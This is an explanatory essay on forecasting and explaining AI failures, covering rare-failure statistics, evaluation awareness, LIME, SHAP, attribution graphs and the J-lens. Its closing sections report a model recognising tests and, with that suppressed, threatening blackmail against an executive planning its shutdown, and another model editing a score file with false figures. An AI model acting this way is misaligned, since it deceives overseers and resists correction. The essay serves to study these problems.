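On familiar tasks, the demand ratings did no better than Llama, though their assessor took four seconds to train instead of 300 hours. They had an advantage on new benchmarks, where word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The probabilities from the demand ratings differed from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. The ratings are therefore better for estimating how many answers in a batch will be wrong than for identifying which ones.

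The drop on new benchmarks was larger for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the range of tasks and a shortage of questions hard enough that the best models get them wrong. They expect a broader set of questions to help, which is plausible, but stronger models will also require harder questions.

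*Nature* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) drew on the rated questions to study AI systems' propensities, meaning what they tend to do rather than what they can do.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that the scales explain failures. The explanation is roughly like a teacher saying that a pupil failed an exam because he is weak at algebra. It may help in choosing a model, but it doesn't describe the calculation that produced the wrong answer.

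### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Some failures are so rare that a test may contain no examples of them. Suppose a lender runs 3,000 independent tests of a system and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 failures in a million decisions. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. A system that failed once in 10,000 decisions would pass all 3,000 tests about three times in four. The lender would need about three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. The tests also have to be independent. If they consist of 100 questions in 30 wordings each, they may be little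 more informative than 100 tests, for which the bound is about 3%.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a question that gets a harmless answer nearly every time may occasionally get a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each question, which gives more information than recording only whether one answer was harmful. They do this by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of questions, and extend the trend to larger numbers of questions.

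Suppose that the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. With ten times as many questions, the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 questions would then have an exponent of 2.67, or a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60. In general,

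−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

where Q(n) is the probability that only one question in n exceeds. The researchers estimate c and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also deals with floods larger than any on record.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested several of Anthropic's Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. It was too low, the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the results instead of focusing on the extremes, was too low 72% of the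 time.

The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these larger errors probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. But tiny probabilities matter when a model answers billions of questions, and Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts at anything like that scale.

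Their aggregate measure shows why. It is the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the questions:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 10,000 questions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%, even though no single question looks dangerous.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found many cases where a supposedly safe model rarely produced harmful outputs but would still produce some at the scale of real use. Its method requires building an unsafe version of the model, so people without access to the weights can't use it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the agent itself more predictable, by training it so that tests on a small set of tasks give a better idea of its worst behaviour on a large set. This is close to what *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*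 called for, although the agent's predictable failures may still be severe.

### When real use differs from the tests

The bound of 1 in 1,000 depends on real cases resembling the tests. Suppose the lender's system reads bank statements and fails on one in 20 statements from foreign banks but never on domestic ones. If one test in 1,000 uses a foreign statement, the 3,000 tests will include about three, and the system will probably pass every test. Then the lender opens a branch where one applicant in five uses a foreign bank. The system fails on 1% of applications there, which is ten times the bound.

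The drop in AUROC from 0.84 to 0.75 on new benchmarks is a measured example of the same problem, though it concerns exam-like questions and not borrowers. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the questions change. They suggest taking test questions from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that people may adapt their questions to the model or start using it for new purposes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's method for estimating how often a behaviour will occur with prompts like those in real use also becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

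A language model may also behave differently because it is being tested. It can detect clues that a conversation is a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness. It might then behave better than usual, or worse if it treats the consequences as unreal, so test results could be misleading in either direction. A fixed scoring formula doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same score to the same inputs whether or not the applicant is real.

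In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones, so tests may be becoming a less reliable way to predict how models behave in real use.

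These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked directly, not how often they notice one unprompted or whether they then act differently. The records of real use came from public sources and may not be typical. Part of the difference depended on which model had written the answers in a record, since all the models tended to judge conversations with Claude as more like real use. Li and colleagues adjusted some of their results for this, but not the range of 0.76 to 0.89.

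There is other evidence that a model's ability to recognise tests matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with awareness of tests, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test 20% of the time early in training and 80% of the time later. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, so reading what it writes is not a reliable check. If such a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can put a bound on how often it fails in tests, but it may fail at a different rate with customers.

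### The refused applicant

Suppose the lender could forecast its scoring model's mistakes very well. Refusing the applicant was a mistake if she would have repaid. If her score of 0.30 is accurate, there is a 30% chance that refusing her was a mistake. A separate assessor could improve on this estimate only by using information that the scoring model lacks or handles badly. If the assessor's estimate were much higher, the lender would have a good reason to ask an employee to look at her file.

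But the lender could not check that forecast in her own case, even if it tested the assessor by lending to some people it would normally refuse. She also couldn't learn from the forecast whether the missed payment was really hers, since the same clerical error could mislead an assessor that reads the same file. Nor could she learn that she would have got the loan with only one of the two marks. Another applicant could have the same 30% chance of a mistaken refusal because of different facts, so neither of them could work out from the number what to change.

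## Do explanations built from inputs and outputs show how a decision was made?

An applicant who is given a forecast that a refusal is probably mistaken still doesn't know which facts led to the refusal. Post-hoc explanation methods are meant to identify those facts, usually by changing a model's inputs and seeing how the output changes. The best known are LIME and SHAP, which are both feature attribution methods, and counterfactual explanations.

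None of these can reveal the calculation, because different calculations can produce the same outputs. The invented lender's program might subtract penalties from 0.70, while another might look up the applicant in a list of the four possible scores. A method that uses only inputs and outputs must give the same explanation for both programs. It can at most show how the score depends on the inputs, and even that is difficult when there are many inputs.

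### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It makes many altered copies of a case, each with some features removed, and runs the model on them. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The penalties and bonuses in that formula are the explanation. LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

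Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, and π(z) measures how close z is to the original. A limit on the number of features in g keeps it short enough to read.

The refused applicant has two marks against her, so there are only four versions of her file. Suppose LIME gives her actual file a weight of 1, the versions with one mark removed a weight of ½, and the version with neither mark a weight of ¼. The best-fitting formula starts at about 0.77 and subtracts 0.30 for the missed payment and 0.15 for the short tenancy. This gives her about 0.32, close to her real score of 0.30. The typical applicant, who has neither mark, gets about 0.77, which is further from the real score of 0.70. Some error is unavoidable because no formula that adds up fixed penalties can match all four scores.

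The penalties also depend on the weights. They would be 0.275 and 0.125 if all four versions counted equally, and would approach 0.35 and 0.20 if the weights fell off very steeply. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that LIME is faithful near the case being explained, and they warn that it may fail even there if the model is far from linear. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result.

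### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing the facts about an applicant one at a time and recording how much each one changes the score. The change may depend on which facts are already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. In symbols:

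φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is input i's share, called its Shapley value, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in the set S are known. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

With two marks there are two possible orders, so each fraction is ½.

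| Order | Effect of missed payment | Effect of short tenancy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 0.70 to 0.50 (−0.20) | 0.50 to 0.30 (−0.20) |
| Short tenancy first | 0.65 to 0.30 (−0.35) | 0.70 to 0.65 (−0.05) |
| Average | −0.275 | −0.125 |

The two averages add up to −0.40, which accounts for the whole fall from 0.70 to 0.30.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares that meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the output and the starting value. An absent input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its share must not fall.

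The proof determines how the lender should divide the difference, but not which starting score to measure it from. The table starts from the typical applicant's score, whereas Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average output. Suppose one applicant in five has missed a payment, half have a short tenancy, and the two are unrelated. The average score is then 0.62, and the applicant's shares become −0.25 and −0.07.

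Exact calculation is often impractical, since 20 inputs can be combined into more than a million sets. Most models also can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other records. It often treats the inputs as independent, so it may have the model score an impossible case, such as a 19-year-old who has lived at the same address for 20 years.

### Counterfactual explanations

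A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem of dividing responsibility. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The paper's general form lists the values that led to a score and other values that would have produced a different score with everything else unchanged.

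Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, because the smallest change may be one the applicant can't make. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. They accept that a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on outside facts without describing the model's internal logic. They see this as partly an advantage, since a layperson could not follow millions of interacting variables and the lender doesn't have to publish its model.

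Removing only the missed payment would have raised the refused applicant's score to 0.65, and removing only the short tenancy would have raised it to 0.50, both above the threshold of 0.40.

SHAP therefore makes the missed payment look more than twice as important as the short tenancy, while the counterfactuals treat the two alike. Both are correct, because the Shapley values divide up the score, while the counterfactuals show what would change the decision. If the lender applied SHAP to the decision instead, counting a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0, each mark would get −0.5, because whichever was added second would turn a loan into a refusal.

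The applicant would be misled if she read a Shapley value as the amount she could gain. If she thought a longer stay would restore 0.125, she would expect a score of 0.425, but she would get 0.50. If the threshold were 0.45, she would wrongly conclude that waiting was pointless.

Counterfactuals can also mislead her, because in real life changing one input usually changes others. Someone who changes jobs to earn £45,000 also starts again at zero years with her employer, which the lender may count against her. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Karimi and others that recommending the right action generally requires perfect knowledge of how the inputs affect one another. Lenders seldom have that knowledge, and they can't get it from repayment records alone.

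### Sanity checks on saliency maps

Some methods use the model's internals. Many saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image, are based on gradients, meaning how fast the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. These methods might therefore seem closer to how the model actually reaches its decision.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so an explanation of that learning should change when the weights change. For the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient with respect to the inputs is the pair of weights. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either throughout or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from a network trained on correctly labelled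 images with maps from one trained on the same images with shuffled labels.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced saliency maps that did not depend on the model's weights or the training data. Such a map could outline the bird in a photograph even if the network had learned nothing about birds. Haufe and colleagues note that saliency maps often look like the output of a simple edge detector.

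*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the task. In its experiments, Guided Backpropagation passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. So a method that fails on one set of images may still be informative on another. Passing is also weak evidence, because a map can change when the model's weights change and still highlight the wrong things.

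### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on one decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy contribute to a loan refusal in one explanation and count against refusal in another. Nearly all of them thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

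Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. The simplest is the proportion of the top k features that two explanations share, so two lists of five with three features in common score 0.6. They compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across several kinds of model and data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

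LIME and SHAP gave different numbers for the refused applicant, though both sets follow correctly from the methods' definitions. Because the methods can disagree in this way, a lender can't present whichever list its software produces as the reason for the refusal. People who control the model or the choice of method can also manipulate such explanations.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training a model for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy, with a setting that controls how much weight agreement gets. This makes the explanations easier to use, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods which satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so their agreement may come from the axioms they share.

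A single method can also give different explanations when developers retrain the model. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 paper on neural networks that read electrocardiograms, compared networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. All predicted well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. The correlation was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the trace should matter. The paper treats this as a weakness of attribution methods. Some of the disagreement may instead come from the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models rely on different evidence. In that case, a map could accurately show what one network relies on and still be a poor guide to heart disease.

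*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose a lender's records include salary and monthly bank deposits, which carry nearly the same information. One accurate model relies mostly on salary and another mostly on deposits. A ranking that puts the two features in the same order for both models is wrong about one of them. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete.

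The paper's remedy is to average the attributions over many models. This is reasonable for finding which features tend to matter, but one model refused the applicant, and the average may not describe that model. The paper is a preprint, but a computer has checked its proofs. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the 16 axioms, though not that the axioms fit a particular lender's models.

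### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known theoretical objection to feature attribution. It concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the case being explained. A method is complete if its attributions for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

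The theorem also assumes that the inputs can take a rich range of values and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the case. The class of possible models must be flexible enough to include functions that bend several times, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Now suppose that someone wants to know how the model behaves near the case, for example whether a slightly longer stay at an address would raise the score. She has a rule that answers yes or no from the attribution alone. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, whatever the rule,

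worst-case sensitivity + worst-case specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule returns yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the chance that it returns no when the true answer is no. Each is calculated for the model in the class on which the rule does worst. Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a fair coin would score ½ on both, which also adds up to 1. In this sense, the attribution can be no better than random guessing.

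Suppose a model's score depends only on how long an applicant has lived at her current address. She has been there for a year and scores 0.50, while the average score is 0.60. A complete attribution method must assign the whole difference, −0.10, to her time at the address. In one model, the score might rise steadily after the first year, while in another it falls for six months and then climbs steeply. If both models give her 0.50 and average 0.60, the attribution is the same for both, so she can't use it to work out whether staying three more months would raise her score.

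The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP is useless on a typical model. It also doesn't cover linear models. In a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP gives each input a share equal to its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so a reader who knows the share and the distance can work out the weight. A gradient is also enough for questions about very small changes. The theorem doesn't apply to the invented lender's two yes-or-no marks either, where anyone with access to the model can check all four combinations.

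Later work has mostly confirmed the limit or found ways around it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that ordinary attributions can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed. Similarly, if the lender's explanation separately lists the extra penalty for having both marks, the applicant can work out all four scores. The right groups are hard to find when there are thousands of inputs. In 2026 the genomics paper *Addressing biases and limitations in feature attribution for circRNA modification profiling* still treated the impossibility results as a current problem. It warned that SHAP values may depend on the choice of baseline and called for evidence beyond the attributions.

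### Inputs that matter only to the model

Haufe and colleagues raise a different problem. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model will use age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusually high. Age then improves the prediction even though age alone carries no information about who has the disease. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

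In the simplest case, a model predicts an outcome Y from two inputs, X₂, which is unrelated to Y, and X₁, which equals Y − X₂. The best model adds X₁ and X₂, which gives exactly Y. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods can all assign importance to inputs like X₂, which are called suppressors. The usual tests of faithfulness don't catch this, because removing X₂ makes the predictions worse.

Haufe and colleagues treat this as a failure of the methods, but the attribution is right that the formula uses X₂. The mistake is to conclude that X₂ is informative about Y. If an auditor finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, the attribution alone doesn't show whether the model is using sex to predict performance or to remove the influence of sex from some other input.

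The same objection applies to interpretable models. A linear formula short enough to print on a refusal letter can still contain a suppressor, so someone could read every term without knowing why it is there. Haufe and colleagues describe a partial fix called Pattern, which relates each input separately to the fitted model. It correctly gives no importance to X₂ in their examples. Newer versions, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend the idea to non-linear models and have done better than older methods on some benchmarks, but they identify the right inputs only under certain conditions.

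### The questions these methods can answer

Defenders of post-hoc methods can concede most of this and reply that the methods answer narrower questions well. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of question that explanations address, including "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to". Weld thinks the best test of whether people understand a model is whether they can answer "what if" questions by predicting how a change to an input would change the output. They don't need to know the calculation to pass this test. Weld accepts that a simplified explanation inherently differs from how the system works, and wants people to be able to keep asking questions until they are satisfied.

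Counterfactuals have the strongest claim to show how a decision was made, because they address a specific question about whether the model would have approved the applicant if a particular fact had been different. An auditor can check the answer by changing that fact and running the model again. But this doesn't show whether the same change in the applicant's life would make her more likely to repay.

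SHAP divides the difference between a score and a stated baseline among the model's inputs. This can help a lender understand why this month's scores are lower than last month's, provided everyone uses the same baseline.

LIME estimates which features affect the output in cases similar to the one being explained, and it can expose a model that relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the posts held back for testing correctly. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME doesn't have to measure each word's influence exactly to expose this kind of flaw, since a developer who sees "Posting" near the top of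 the list of influential words knows that something is wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with the question and running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than a general-purpose attribution. The four runs on the refused applicant's file would show exactly how her score depends on the two marks, including the extra penalty of 0.15 for having both, but not why the model learned that penalty. Past borrowers with both marks may really have defaulted more often, or the training data may have contained only a handful of them, most of whom happened to default. Somebody would have to check the lender's records of those borrowers to find out.

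## Can we see how a language model reaches a decision?

We can get two kinds of evidence about a language model's decision beyond its inputs and outputs. The developer can record the model's internal activity as it runs, and many models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Suppose the lender gives the applicant's file to a language model, which writes a paragraph of reasoning and then recommends refusing the loan. That paragraph may not describe what produced the recommendation, even though it reads like an explanation.

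### Features and attribution graphs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with units called neurons. Studying neurons one by one reveals little, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This may be because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

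Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, dealt with this by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. Its units are called features. The training minimises

Σ |ŷ − y|² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where y is the output of an MLP layer, ŷ is the imitation, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty keeps most features inactive at any moment, and many of those that remain active respond to something a person can recognise. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

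The researchers then substitute the features for the MLP layers to build a replacement model. For a smaller test model with 18 layers, the replacement's top choice of next token matched the original's about half the time, in a test that left out the easiest tokens. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original and make the attention layers do what they did in the original run. The output then matches exactly, but the replacement may still reach it by different steps.

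An attribution graph is a diagram of these steps. It has a node for each input token, active feature, correction and likely output, and arrows that show how much each node contributes to later ones:

strength of arrow = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 3. A "capital" feature might contribute another 2, bringing the total to 5. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so software removes the weak ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained. People then group similar features by hand.

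Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut at the same time.

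A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by changing the activity of some features in the original model and observing the effects. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some of the effects on other features follow automatically from how the researchers make the change, so Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the best evidence.

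One example from Lindsey and colleagues is closer to a real decision. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper right abdomen, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and contributed to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits the other diagnosis in the graph, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. This was a textbook case, and the researchers warn against treating it as a reason to trust a model's medical answers.

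### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku answers 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59. When asked how it got that answer, it describes adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, which is the method taught in school.

The attribution graph instead shows two routes running in parallel. One group of features estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into a sum near 92. Another group works out the last digit. It includes a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and this feature supports answers that end in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The graph contains no step that carries a 1.

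Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit of the answer and left its rough size unchanged. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the idea of two separate routes, but the account of how the model computes the last digit is evidently incomplete.

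Other researchers have found similar methods in other models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) also describes one process that approximates the size of the answer and another that handles properties such as whether it is odd or even. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix. The models appear to add by rotating this helix, rather like the hands of a clock. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found are roughly coarse and fine versions of the same method. So even for two-digit addition, researchers have several partly compatible descriptions of what a model does.

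Haiku's false account of its method need not be a lie. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition from training text full of people describing how to carry the 1. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until it got sums right, and nothing required the resulting method to match the explanation. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of letters refusing loans could easily give reasons for a refusal that don't match how it reached the decision.

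### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. There is no comparable figure for a random sample of real decisions. The success rate there would probably be lower, since researchers tend to try short prompts that they expect to understand.

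The largest gap in the graphs is that they don't explain attention. They show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because of features that mark B as the answer, but not how it picked 1945 over the other dates. A lender who asked why the model focused on the missed payment and ignored ten years of steady income could get an equally uninformative answer.

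Researchers have begun to fill this gap. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention in terms of pairs of features and add the results to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs only a single run and no replacement model to identify the signals that cause attention.

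The corrections leave another gap because nobody can interpret them. Haiku refused a harmful request with scrambled spelling, but almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a decision can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model invented a fact, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

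The feature labels are uncertain too. Ameisen and colleagues made many labelling mistakes even with addition, where they could check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They expect it to be much harder to tell apart dozens of features for slightly different kinds of refusal.

Finally, the replacement model may produce the same output as the original through different steps. The strength of the link between two features in a graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect that removing the first had on the second. This is high enough to make the graphs useful for generating hypotheses. But when the researchers made the same change in both models, the differences between the effects grew considerably from layer to layer.

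Outsiders can check some of this work. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing software in May 2025, and *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the graphs as partly revealing a model's steps. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. People outside a company can make such graphs only for models whose weights are public, so a lender that rents a closed model has to rely on the vendor.

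### DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team became doubtful about this approach in 2025. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published that March, the team used sparse autoencoders, which break activity into features much as transcoders do, to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's raw activity did better than one that used the features, especially on requests unlike those in its training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

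In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the team went further in the essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had become pessimistic about reverse engineering a model almost completely, and proposed working on specific safety problems instead. Researchers would measure progress on tasks with checkable results and try the simplest method first, even if that was just reading the chain of thought. Interpretability would then have a measure of progress similar to the scores that made research on accuracy so productive.

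The March result is a serious objection to using features as detectors, but it doesn't show that they are useless for investigation. Researchers can train a classifier for harmful intent only if they already suspect it and have examples of it. Lindsey and colleagues argue that forming the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, and that a graph can lead researchers to one nobody had thought of. But they also warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous process, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. The two groups disagree more about whether near-complete understanding is a sensible goal than about what the tools can do today.

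### Reading words the model does not write

Newer work from Anthropic looks for concepts that a model is using but has not written down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), published in July, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They nudge the activity at some layer and measure how the final layer changes, both at that token and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand texts to get a matrix J for each layer. The lens then turns any internal activity h into a score for every token the model knows:

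scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the table the model uses to turn its final activity into tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts them into shares that add up to 1. The few highest-scoring words are those that the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that these words capture.

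Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" and then asked about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to match, so several calculations used the same internal pattern.

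The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed it, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether a text was positive or negative about as well as before. In one test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space. The model named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish.

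Gurnee and colleagues did not test loan decisions, but sorting loan files into good and bad risks may be more like judging the tone of a review than working out how many legs a spider has. If so, the reason for refusing a loan might never appear in the J-space.

The lens has been more obviously useful for finding what a model's text leaves out. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It did not, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour had therefore depended at least partly on recognising the test, which is also why failure rates from tests are hard to trust.

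In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance and instead edited the file that held the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the J-space as the model typed the false figures. Anthropic takes this as a sign of the model's intention, but a single word can't show whether the model was planning to manipulate the score or merely representing its action as manipulation.

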